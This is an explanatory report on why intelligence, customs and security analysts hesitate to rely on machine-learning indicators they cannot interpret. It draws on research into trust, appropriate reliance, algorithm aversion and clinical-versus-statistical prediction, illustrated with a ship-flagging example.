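# Why analysts distrust machine-learning indicators they cannot interpret, and how appropriate trust in analytic tools is built

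## What an indicator is and what it means to rely on one properly

An indicator is a score, flag or alert offered as a sign that something of interest is happening or about to happen. Doctors, weather forecasters, customs officers and intelligence analysts have used indicators, such as a falling barometer, since long before computers produced any. A growing number now come from machine learning, in which a program derives a scoring rule from past examples. Experts often hesitate to act on these scores, and a common complaint is that they cannot tell where a score came from. How serious this complaint is depends on what the score is for and who has to answer for acting on it.

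Suppose a customs agency uses a tool that scores every ship due into port from 0 to 1 and flags those with high scores as possible smugglers. One morning it flags a fifteen-year-old bulk carrier with a score of 0.79, and an analyst has until the evening to decide whether to recommend a search. A search would tie up a boarding team for a day, hold the cargo on the quay, and leave other ships unsearched, but missing a smuggler would also do harm. Nothing else in the ship's file stands out, so the analyst calls the developer to ask why the tool flagged it. The developer says only that the tool is a support vector machine.

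The developer correctly said that the indicator was a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM learns a boundary between two classes of examples, here ships that turned out to be smuggling and ships that did not, and scores a new ship by which side of the boundary it falls on and how far away it is. But the analyst wanted a justification, meaning grounds for believing this particular output, and the developer only named the method that computed it.

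The case is invented, but port authorities face something close to it when they choose which foreign ships to inspect for safety. In *Efficient and explainable ship selection planning in port state control* (2022), Yan, Wu and colleagues reported that inspectors in Hong Kong boarded only about 13% of the foreign ships that called there in 2019, and that the port charged about 420 US dollars for the first hour of a follow-up inspection. They trace the use of SVMs to identify risky ships to 2007. The customs analyst's task is harder than the safety inspectors' in one respect, because smugglers have a strong motive to find out what the tool looks for and avoid it.

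### What the analyst has to answer for

In this report, an analyst is a subject-matter expert who turns evidence into a judgement that others act on, and who must be able to defend it. A customs analyst, for example, writes a recommendation, and an operations chief relies on it to send a team aboard a ship. If the team finds nothing, the chief will want to know what the recommendation was based on.

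The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, put this duty in writing in *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must identify the sources and methods behind a judgement and describe whatever affects their quality. They must also explain what makes them uncertain, separate evidence from assumptions, and assess plausible alternative explanations. The standards define terms for probability, such as "likely", which means 55 to 80%. The Belfer Center (2024) traces the standards to a US law that drew on the inquiries into the September 11 attacks and into weapons of mass destruction. That law called for an official responsible for the integrity of finished analysis.

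Nothing about the bulk carrier's flag score of 0.79 shows that it is a probability, though under these rules it looks like a "likely". A distance from a boundary becomes a probability only after somebody converts it and checks the result against what happened. The analyst also could not describe the quality of the method, because she knows only its name. The directive exempts purely law-enforcement information, so it might not bind a customs officer, but it fairly describes what anyone in her position owes to the person who will act.

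In *Trustable AI*, an article on naval intelligence, Dorton and Harper imagine a commander who asks an analyst how she reached her findings and gets only ".79" for an answer. The commander would probably not base a serious decision on those findings. Dorton and Harper see no reason to accept from a machine an answer that the commander would not accept from a person. The agencies have not settled what a better answer would look like. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, analysts are still experimenting with how to validate and cite the output of AI tools, and how much confidence to place in it.

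### Checklists and learned scores

Older kinds of indicator are mostly lists of warning signs that experts choose in advance and then watch for. One example is the *Ship Risk Profile* used by the Paris MoU, a group of maritime authorities that inspect foreign ships under a common agreement. It classifies ships as high, standard or low risk using factors such as type, company performance and inspection record over the previous 36 months, and the group publishes a calculator that anyone can use to work out a ship's profile. In one version of the underlying points table, a bulk carrier gets two points for its type, one more if it is over twelve years old, and two if it sails under a flag with a very poor record. A fifteen-year-old bulk carrier under such a flag would score five, the threshold for high risk. An analyst could explain that score to her chief by adding up the points, and she could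 challenge it by pointing out, for example, that an inspector had entered the wrong year of construction.

A machine-learning indicator may use much the same facts. *Machine learning approaches for identifying substandard ships in port state control inspections* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that combines a support vector machine with a neural network and uses eight factors, including the ship's type, age and flag. Experts chose the points in the Paris table, whereas this model took its weights from 46,658 past inspections. Inspectors had detained the ship in 1,363 of them. Wang and colleagues present this as a gain in objectivity, because critics object that points systems rest on the experts' own opinions.

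Learned models may also be more accurate. Yan and colleagues used the factors in the existing Asia-Pacific scheme, or close relatives of them, and their models picked out up to 60% more deficiencies and nearly 40% more detentions than that scheme did. The second figure rests on few ships, because the test set held only 23 detentions. But with a learned model, the user can no longer explain a ship's score over the telephone by adding up its points. An analyst can see how a checklist's total is calculated, but the total may still be a poor guide to which ships are dangerous. Reciting the sum defends the arithmetic, and perhaps the experts' reasons for each item, but it doesn't show that ships with five points are in fact worse than ships with three.

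An interpretable model is simple enough for its user to follow how it reaches each output, as with the points table. If the user cannot follow this, the model is opaque. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate procedure produces afterwards. For example, Yan and colleagues used a breakdown that credited each fact about a ship with a share of its predicted risk.

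### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

People usually describe the analyst's hesitation as a lack of trust in the tool, but "trust" can mean several different things. Most of the work of separating these meanings goes back to Lee and See's 2004 review of automation research. *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and vulnerable. The customs analyst is both, since she does not know what is in the hold and will take the blame if she is wrong.

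Lee and See distinguish trust from a willingness to act and from the act itself, although other writers had defined it as one or the other. On their account, beliefs about a tool shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to use only if circumstances allow. An analyst may trust the tool but never open it because she has no time, or distrust it but forward every flag because her chief insists. Reliance is what she does with the output, whatever she says about trusting it.

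Trustworthiness, by contrast, is how much a tool deserves to be relied on. It is a property of the tool, so it stays the same whether the analyst is naturally credulous or suspicious.

Reliance is appropriate when a person follows the tool where it is right and overrides it where it is wrong. For a flagged ship there are four possibilities:

| | Analyst follows the flag | Analyst overrides the flag |
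|---|---|---|
| **Tool right: the ship is smuggling** | Appropriate reliance: officers search and find the contraband | Under-reliance: the contraband gets through |
| **Tool wrong: the ship is clean** | Over-reliance: officers spend a day on an innocent ship | Appropriate reliance: the team goes elsewhere |

The absence of an alert is also output. If the tool gives a smuggler's ship a low score and the analyst clears it for that reason, she has over-relied on the tool, just as she would have by acting on a false alarm.

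The table is hard to fill in because nobody searches the ship when the analyst overrides a flag, so in most cases nobody learns which box the decision belonged in. A high rate of agreement with a good tool is also weak evidence of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will mostly be right but will merely be complying. They use a definition from earlier work, in which appropriate reliance requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

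### Where the aim of appropriate reliance comes from

Lee and See began with cases where people trusted automation too much or too little. Pilots trusted an autopilot and did not take over while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. Raising trust across the board would reduce the second kind of failure but worsen the first, so Lee and See's first piece of advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

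On their account, trust is appropriate when it matches what the automation can do. They add two refinements that matter for the ship tool. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity is whether that trust attaches to particular functions and moments or only to the system as a whole. Suppose the tool does well on container ships, whose movements are well documented, and badly on fishing boats. An analyst who trusts it moderately for both may have the right level of trust on average, but will rely on it too little for container ships and too much for fishing boats.

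To get the match right, a person needs what Lee and See classify as performance, process and purpose information. Performance is what the automation does, including its past record. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. The statement "It's a support vector machine" gives a little information about process, but none about the tool's record or whether its designers intended it for bulk carriers.

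Experiments covered in the review found that small faults with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, apparently because operators can learn to work around an error they can anticipate. Surprisingly, more trusting people were better at spotting failures in one experiment, where those who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures and low scorers caught 18.7%. Distrust can also persist because operators who distrust a system do not use it, and so see little of what it can do. The ship analyst is somewhat better placed because she can watch the scores while still choosing ships by the old method, although she will find out whether the scores were right only for ships that somebody searches.

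Because trust depends on understanding, Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs well, from "trustable" automation, whose users can judge when to rely on it. The most capable algorithm may be too complex for anyone to judge, and they allow that a simpler, weaker one could sometimes serve better, though in 2004 they left this as a question for research. Much of their evidence comes from people supervising autopilots and simulated industrial plants, where the operator either engages the automation or does not. An analyst can instead treat a score as one piece of evidence among several and give it more or less weight.

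### Why trust is not the goal

Stracuzzi and Speed (2020) address that looser choice in *Research Needs for Trusted Analytics in National Security Settings*, a briefing from Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US nuclear security agency. They try to refute what they call the prevailing hypothesis, that distrust keeps people from using analytic tools. Developers who believe this improve the tool, provide more information about its method or explain its predictions, and expect trust, use and benefit to follow. If the answer "support vector machine" did not satisfy the analyst, such a developer would explain how support vector machines work.

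Stracuzzi and Speed reply that "trust is not the goal". They grant that it matters, since people seldom use tools they distrust, but they deny that one step guarantees the next. The analyst might trust the ship tool because a colleague strongly recommends it, and trust it as much for fishing boats as for anything else, which would not be appropriate trust. Or she might know that it is weak on fishing boats but still, with forty arrivals to clear before her shift ends, pass the top of the list straight to the boarding team. She would then be using the tool inappropriately even though her trust in it was appropriate. The studies that Lee and See review provide decent evidence for this sort of lapse. People who had to monitor reliable automation alongside other tasks missed failures that people with no other tasks almost always caught, and experienced pilots did no better than novices.

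Even appropriate use does not guarantee better decisions. Stracuzzi and Speed list what can still go wrong, including complacency and a declining ability to notice the tool's errors or take over when it fails. An analyst who has rightly followed the tool for two years may have stopped reading cargo manifests, and so be of little help when it breaks down. They add that people who say they distrust a tool may let it sway them anyway. An analyst who distrusts the tool but has seen its output of 0.79 may read an ordinary crew list more suspiciously.

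This argument rests on a literature survey, which found that the field had too little theory and too few solid experiments. The survey shows that one step can occur without the next, but not how often this happens. Later evidence collected by Raees and Papangelis also suggests that trust scores are a poor guide to whether people rely on AI appropriately. Yet 20 of the 22 studies they analysed used novices, who, unlike working analysts, don't have to answer to a superior for their judgments.

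Stracuzzi and Speed also explain why an observer cannot infer trust from behaviour alone. In their example, a doctor makes a diagnosis using a patient's coronavirus test, symptoms and history, along with some knowledge of other diseases. If the diagnosis differs from the best one the evidence allows, the doctor may have given the test too much or too little weight, which would be a fault of trust. But the doctor may instead have misjudged a symptom, considered something irrelevant, weighed everything correctly and then reasoned badly, or seen a run of patients in whom the test performed differently. Similarly, an analyst who overrides the flag on the bulk carrier may distrust the tool, or she may know that the ship's odd detour, which raised its score, was to avoid a storm. An observer would need to know what she knew and how she weighed it to tell which explanation is right.

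## Finding out why analysts hold back

In June 2017 Jason Matheny told an industry forum that analysts would not use a system unless they understood how it produced a result and could "defend that result to a policymaker". Matheny was then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. Nearly half of IARPA's projects involved machine learning, according to MeriTalk, a government-technology news outlet, so he had good reason to worry whether anyone would use the results.

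The customs analyst with the flagged bulk carrier would recognise Matheny's description, but he was giving a research manager's opinion, and analysts may have other reasons not to use a tool. An analyst who could defend a flag might still ignore it because the last nine flagged ships were clean, or because the list reaches her after the boarding team has left. If the agency guesses the reason wrongly, it may pay a developer to add an explanation to every score when the problem is that the scores arrive too late.

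### Asking about particular incidents

General questions about trust tend to get general answers, so Dorton and Harper used the critical incident technique, an interview method that the psychologist John Flanagan described in 1954. They asked people with experience of intelligence work to name an AI tool they had used and recount an event, or a series of events, that made them gain or lose trust in it. The researchers then noted which of about a dozen factors from earlier research appeared in each story, including usefulness, false alarms, endorsement by others and concern about losing one's job.

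An agency with an unused tool can borrow questions from Dorton and Stanley's *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)* (2024), which includes a full script for a 30-to-45-minute interview. Most of the interview is spent on the participant's account of an incident with the tool. Beforehand, the interviewer asks whether the participant had any say in adopting the tool, how much training they received, and whether the tool does work that they used to do. Afterwards, the interviewer asks whether it was clear why the tool did what it did, what the participant now does differently, and what they wish they had known. Participants also rate their trust before the incident, after it and today, and say what would move them to the opposite end of the scale. The question about what they do differently is especially valuable because it concerns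 reliance on the tool rather than attitude towards it.

Dorton and Harper's early sample from naval intelligence contained nine stories, four about gaining trust and five about losing it. Explainability was a factor in eight, including all five about losing trust. Usefulness was a factor in three gains and three losses. Errors and false alarms came up in three of the losses and none of the gains, while a colleague's endorsement helped in two of the gains and came up in none of the losses. Nobody cited predictability, perhaps because, as one participant said, submarine warfare always involves ambiguous information.

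Eight out of nine is less decisive than it sounds, because Dorton and Harper defined explainability broadly, as how well a person can understand what a tool is doing, why and how. In one story, a ship's captain could not tell whether it was safe to override a navigation tool's recommendations. In another, search and rescue planners didn't understand the theory behind a mapping product and so could not find the errors in it. The captain and the planners needed to know when the tool was wrong, which is a different problem from defending a conclusion to a superior and may need a different remedy.

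The fuller study, Dorton and Harper (2022), *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, again found explainability prominent, this time alongside performance. Most incidents involved two or more factors, so an interviewer who stops at the first reason an analyst gives will probably miss something. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, re-examined the study's 30 incidents and found 27 instances in which somebody else's dealings with a tool had changed the participant's trust in it. Ten concerned whether users or subject experts had helped to develop the tool, and seven concerned how people had prepared its data. One participant complained that the analysts who labelled training examples could not answer "I don't know". Dorton concedes that such a complaint may simply be a sign of poor performance.

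Recalled incidents have limits as evidence. Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* that people who describe past cases make errors, distort events and leave things out. The technique also favours dramatic events. An analyst who tried a tool for a week and drifted back to her old method may have no defining event to report, and one who never opened it has none. Counting how often a factor appears in these accounts does not measure how much it contributed to anyone's decision to stop using a tool.

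People can also be wrong about how much they rely on a tool. In research published by the National Intelligence University (2023), participants said they relied more on an AI agent's advice when it came with a fuller explanation, but their decisions showed that they had not. Interviews are therefore useful for collecting possible reasons why analysts don't use a tool, but to find out which ones are responsible, someone has to observe what analysts do with its output.

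### When the analyst cannot defend the output

Matheny's reason fits what is known about how analysts work. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, by Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, reports interviews with six experienced analysts in UK Defence Intelligence, whose work covered topics including cyber threats, maritime activity and terrorist groups. Each analyst described one memorable task from start to finish. Four of the six said colleagues challenged their hypotheses before anything went to a customer. Four also said they recorded their judgements and caveats, with a trail back to the source reports.

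A bare score gives those colleagues nothing to challenge except the number. Hepenstal et al. add that it keeps the analyst from using her own expertise, because she can't see which lines of inquiry the system explored or which arguments it relied on. They infer this from interviews about analysis in general, not about a tool the six interviewees had rejected. The inference is reasonable, and it suggests that an analyst who says "I can't defend this" may be objecting to missing information as much as to a method she doesn't understand.

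It also matters who the analyst has to convince. In *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026), practitioners who track cyber threats to financial firms said that nobody could defend using AI to an auditor without clear documentation, and that this made analysts reluctant to use it. A file recording how the firm tested and approved the tool may satisfy an auditor, but it would not tell the customs analyst's chief what he wants to know, which is why this ship deserves a search.

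The most direct evidence comes from a large university's security operations centre, where analysts sort through alerts about possible computer intrusions. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork there. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in the centre and built an assistant based on a large language model. For each alert, the assistant searched the centre's logs, looked up suspicious addresses with outside services, and drafted a report. An analyst then reviewed the draft, closed the case, and took responsibility for the decision.

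The first version of the assistant presented its search results as text. The text was correct, but the analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. The analysts told the researchers that they always attached screenshots to their own reports, so the researchers made the assistant include a screenshot of each page it consulted in the draft. Analysts used the assistant on three cases in the four weeks before this change and on 105 in the two months after it.

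Three cases are too few for a proper comparison, as Banstola and colleagues acknowledge, and some of the increase may have come from growing familiarity. Three analysts also accounted for 100 of the 108 cases. Still, it is striking that the screenshots did not show how the language model reasoned. The model could have invented a search result, but it could not produce an image of the page, so an analyst could confirm the fact at a glance and pass the evidence to the case's reviewer. For the customs analyst, the equivalent might be the ship's track and port records attached to the flag.

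### When the analyst cannot tell that the tool is wrong

One of Dorton and Harper's naval stories shows how little information a user may be missing. An aircraft carrier was completing pre-deployment qualifications off Virginia. While the watch supervisor was briefly away, a junior watchstander reported a dangerous aerial threat to the tactical action officer, who nearly sent the crew to battle stations. The officer then realised that the threat could not be there, given the operating area, the range and other intelligence about its location.

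The software had worked as designed. It labeled each contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out, but the watchstander did not know this. A simpler model might not have helped, since the watchstander could have misread a simple rule just as easily. A sentence of training, or a label on the screen that read "worst case not ruled out", might have been enough.

One of Dorton and Stanley's interviewees described a new version of a system that showed the AI's annotations but hid the raw data underneath. Users had relied on faint signals in that data to notice things the AI had missed. They protested, and the developers put the data back.

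People can tolerate a good deal of error once they know where to expect it. A signals intelligence collector in the naval sample found that a tool was good at flagging things worth examining but bad at classifying them, and so used it only for flagging. Another intelligence worker became more confident in an algorithm because its results were consistently imperfect. Both cases fit Lee and See's finding about constant errors.

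Woodhams and colleagues observed this kind of checking among six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency who look for links between serious sexual offences. The tool compares a new offence with past ones and ranks the past ones by the probability that the same person committed both. It also shows how much each of five features contributes to a score, including the distance between the crimes and the similarity of the offender's methods. The researchers tracked the analysts' eye movements and mouse clicks through 16 sessions on real crimes.

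The analysts looked most at the case number, which they needed to find the crime in their other databases. In 12 of the 16 sessions, they opened a separate table of offenders' behaviour at least ten times; this table did not depend on the AI. They treated the ranking as a list of leads. They also pointed out that one of the tool's charts showed incorrect data, so the researchers had to discard the results for that chart.

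The study does not show that the analysts checked because they distrusted the tool, since comparing behaviour is how they link crimes anyway. The researchers also made sure that every list contained at least one true link, although the analysts did not know this, so it is unclear how they would have treated a list with none. Checking also takes time, and Banstola and colleagues observe that automation is pointless if verifying an answer takes longer than doing the work by hand. Analysts who know where a tool is weak can save time by checking only those outputs. Otherwise, they must check every output or risk accepting a wrong one.

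### When the alarms are usually false

In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 computer security practitioners for about an hour each between late 2021 and September 2022. Most participants put effectiveness first, and false alarms were their biggest complaint. One manager said that customers annoyed by the false alarm rate would throw a product out at once. The interviewers had expected to hear about opacity, which researchers commonly regard as the main obstacle to machine learning in security, and participants did find the output hard to reason about.

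Missed attacks bothered participants less. They reasoned that every tool misses some, and that another tool might catch what this one let through. A simpler explanation may also be that everybody hears about a wasted search, while a smuggler who gets through doesn't damage the tool's reputation.

Only two of the 18 interviewees had the job title of security analyst, and seven were managers, so the interviews are better evidence of why organisations reject tools than of why somebody on shift ignores an alert. But *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier studies of practitioners also attributed low adoption to unreliable alarms, along with models that nobody could test adequately for high-security settings.

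Practitioners did not see hand-written rules as a sure solution. Rules are easier to trace in principle, but they grow complicated, and the people who wrote them move to other jobs. The manager who complained about annoyed customers also described analysts searching for whoever wrote a rule to ask what it meant. Explanations would not solve the problem of false alarms. If nine out of ten flagged ships are clean, the agency still wastes nine searches, even if the tool clearly explains why it flagged each ship.

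Some alarms are a nuisance only because the tool lacks local knowledge. At the university, Banstola and colleagues' assistant marked 40 of the 108 cases as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved one kind of network tunnel that would look odd in many workplaces. The analysts knew that students set up such tunnels all the time, but no system the assistant could search contained this base rate. Analysts who keep dismissing the same alert may be able to state the missing fact in one sentence.

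### When the output does not help with the work

An accurate tool can still be useless. Users of one mapping tool in Dorton and Harper's 2022 study believed its output but did not know how to act on it. The tool coloured areas red, yellow and green, and users could not tell whether red meant they should never go there or only be more alert. In another case, developers built predictive models that performed well with enough data, but real operations could never supply that much, and the programme was cancelled.

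This complaint can be mistaken for a demand for explanations, as Mink and colleagues' interviews show. The researchers showed 18 participants four kinds of explanation: the features that most influenced a decision, the model's confidence, similar past examples, and the relevant history of the file or address. Between 14 and 16 participants thought each kind would help, but many wanted to use them to understand the attack rather than the model. One compared machine learning to a car's "check engine light", which signals that something is wrong but leaves the driver to find out what.

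Besides explanations, participants wanted context and next steps. They asked which addresses to block, whether the event resembled a recent one, who might be behind it, and how it fitted into a timeline. Some feared that a wrong explanation would lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack, and one thought suggested actions might conflict with his organisation's approved response plans. A developer who answered the request for "explanations" with only a chart of influential features would have met only part of this need.

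Analysts can find a tool easy to use without agreeing that it is useful. The crime analysts gave their tool its highest marks for being easy to learn and use, but they disagreed about whether it made them more productive. People consulted for the UK government guide *Human centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* asked how they could tell whether an AI was any good, but also whether they needed AI at all. Test results can answer the first question without answering the second.

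Records of use can also make a helpful tool look like a failure. Analysts at the university kept some or all of the assistant's text in 91% of their reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% of cases and kept its recommendation in 69%. In 34 cases they deleted the action it proposed, usually while keeping most of the evidence it had gathered. They found the tool useful for collecting evidence and preferred to judge the cases themselves, but a manager who counted only agreement with the verdict would have concluded that they rejected a third of its work.

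### When the analyst fears blame or replacement

An analyst may have good reason to follow a flag and still decline, because she will suffer the consequences if it is wrong. A software default setting caused the false report on the aircraft carrier, but the tactical action officer lost trust in the watchstander, the supervisor and their whole section. They needed nearly half the deployment to regain that trust, and the watchstander became afraid to make firm calls.

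Analysts can face the same exposure when other people use the output. One participant in Dorton's study worked on a team that needed a month or longer to reach an answer by its own methods. By then, colleagues were relying on an earlier figure from an AI tool, and the team had to tell them that they would need to admit to their bosses that they had been wrong. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), which draws on interviews across several fields, a lawyer said it had become "a little shameful" even to use ChatGPT for legal work. The lawyer's colleagues might think less of anyone who used it, however good the answer was.

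This reason is easy to confuse with an inability to defend the output, because in both cases the analyst worries about what her chief will say. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether she would follow the flag if somebody else signed the recommendation. If she would, more evidence may not change her mind, and her managers need to decide how they will treat a reasonable decision that turns out badly. She probably won't want the decision taken away from her. When the National Crime Agency's analysts helped plan their tool, they asked for automated support and transparency, but they also asked to keep making the final decisions.

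There is little evidence that analysts avoid tools because they fear losing their jobs. Dorton and Harper looked for concern about replacement, among other factors, but do not single it out in any of the nine naval stories. This proves little, since people may hesitate to admit such a fear to an interviewer their employer has let in.

Worry about losing skills is easier to find. Two participants in Dorton's study lost trust in a tool because colleagues had come to depend on it and could no longer recognise its mistakes. Hepenstal and colleagues raise a similar concern about software that would extract names and places from reports automatically. It would save analysts a lot of reading, but they learn what is normal by reading reports, and without that practice they would be slower to notice anything unusual. An analyst who objects for this reason may be right, even though she may also be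 protecting her job.

### Telling the reasons apart

An agency should not take too long over the diagnosis. A participant in the study of financial firms said that once analysts disengage from a tool's results, the tool quickly becomes irrelevant in practice, even if it remains installed. An interviewer could start with a few recent flags that an analyst followed and a few that she ignored. The interviewer can ask what she did after each one, whom she would have had to convince, and what would have changed her decision, and then compare her answers with the tool's logs and her written reports. The analyst may also have a general dislike of algorithms, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, but it makes sense to look for a specific complaint first.

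The signs below are clues to follow up, and one analyst may show several of them.

| Why the analyst holds back | How it tends to show | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| She cannot defend the output | She repeats the tool's searches by hand before citing them, or asks what she is supposed to tell her chief | Evidence that she can check quickly and pass on; documentation of the tool where auditors require it |
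| She cannot tell when it is wrong | She checks everything or nothing, and cannot name a kind of case that the tool handles badly | Access to the raw data; training on default settings, known weaknesses and past failures |
| Its alarms are usually false | She recalls particular wasted searches, or dismisses the same type of alert again and again | A count of how many flags prove real; a stricter threshold or the missing local knowledge |
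| It does not help with her task | She believes the output but does nothing with it, or keeps the evidence and deletes the recommendation | Output redesigned around the decision she has to make, or withdrawal of the tool |
| She will carry the blame | She would follow the flag if someone else signed, or uses the tool privately and leaves it out of her report | Agreement in advance on who answers for errors, and on how managers will judge a reasonable decision that goes wrong |
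| She fears replacement or loss of skill | She objects to the tool's purpose more than to its results, and good results do not reassure her | A plain statement of what will happen to jobs; final decisions left with analysts; regular practice without the tool |

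## Judging whether the reluctance is sound

Once an agency knows why an analyst is reluctant to use a tool, it has to decide whether her reluctance is justified. The customs analyst may believe that the tool's flags are worthless and still catch fewer smugglers without them. Or she may know something about a ship that makes its score irrelevant. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about when an expert should overrule a formula, and much of the evidence favors the formula.

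### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of turning facts into a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the statistical method, someone puts the facts into an equation or table that gives the same answer every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every study. Meehl had first scored one of the studies for the experts, but a critic later corrected its statistics.

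Some of the formulas were crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors favoured each of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study, college counsellors interviewed new students and read their test scores, personality inventories and an eight-page form. An equation using only an aptitude score and high-school grades predicted the women's college grades about as well as the counsellors did, and the men's grades better.

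Anyone could follow Burgess's count, just as anyone can add up the Paris points for a ship. Yet Grove and Meehl describe decades of resistance to methods like his, so analysts might resist even a ship tool they can interpret.

In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues later reviewed 136 studies on health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them, the experts were in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate. In most of the studies the experts had all of the formula's information and more, and their experience made little difference. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so they do not point to a field where experts can expect to do better than a formula.

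An analyst should therefore expect a well-tested formula to weigh the facts at least as well as she does. The reviews offer much less support for a tool that nobody has compared with analysts on cases whose outcomes are known. When a formula and human judges do equally well, Grove and Meehl count the result in the formula's favour because a formula is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. A port that has to buy a tool, maintain it and check its output might count the same result in its analysts' favour.

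### Giving up on a tool after it errs

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) investigated why people choose a human forecaster over a better formula, running five studies with 2,367 participants in a university laboratory and online. In the main task, participants played an admissions officer and used application data to predict how business students had ranked among their classmates. Some first saw a statistical model's predictions for 15 students alongside the true results. Others made their own predictions and saw how those turned out, a third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

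The participants' forecasts contained 15 to 29% more error than the model's in this task, and nearly twice as much in a second task about airline passengers. Even so, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of the group that saw both sets of forecasts, 83% of whom had watched the model do better. The pattern also held in three of the four comparisons that left out anyone who had seen the human do better, but in the fourth the difference could have been chance.

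Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. Participants had heard it was sophisticated, then saw it miss a student's true rank by about 23 percentile points on average. But their own forecasts missed by about 27 points, and seeing this barely lowered their confidence in themselves. After watching the model, they were about equally confident in its forecasts and their own, and most still bet on their own. The customs analyst could make the same mistake. If nine of the last ten ships the tool flagged were clean, she has learned something about the tool, but she also needs to know how many of the ships she picked herself were clean.

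An Air Force Research Laboratory paper, *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), uses the term "all-or-none thinking" for the belief that people should abandon a machine once it makes an error. Some people who believe this also have high expectations of machines, so ordinary mistakes may put them off.

There is some evidence that avoiding algorithms harms firms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms in which those that used forecasting algorithms made fewer errors. But well-run firms may also be more likely to adopt algorithms, so the survey doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the algorithms.

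### How experts treat advice

Other researchers often cite Dietvorst and colleagues as having shown that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants who had not seen the model perform either preferred it to a human or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues measured how far people move towards advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

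If an analyst first puts a ship's risk at 20%, hears that the tool gives 60%, and settles on 30%, she has moved 10 of a possible 40 points, so her weight on advice is 25%. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received a second figure, 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. They moved 45% of the way towards it when they believed it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they believed it came from other people.

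Logg and colleagues also reused Dietvorst's airline task. In their version, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be excessive faith in one's own judgement.

Their last experiment compared 70 people who worked in American national security with 301 members of the public. Participants guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and gave probabilities for three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. Everyone received the same advice, labelled either as an algorithm's or as other people's. The public relied on the advice more when it was labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals relied little on it under either label, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice carried the algorithm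 label.

This evidence challenges the assumption that an experienced analyst's caution is well founded. But the accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, and the advice on one of them was poor. It gave a 12% chance that a North American or European country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and one did on 29 December. The professionals also had little reason to believe the advice. Logg and colleagues told them that it came from an algorithm and described the forecasting tournament behind it, but gave no record of past accuracy. The missing record makes the professionals' caution easier to defend, but it does not explain why they behaved differently from the public, who had no more information than they did.

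Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don’t Know*, also found that people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms. But Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, conclude from earlier research that professionals' reluctance to take an algorithm's advice depends heavily on context.

Training may also make people more selective about which advice they follow. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with algorithmic advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the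 time, against 9.0% for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told testing was still under way, but this description made almost no difference to the public.

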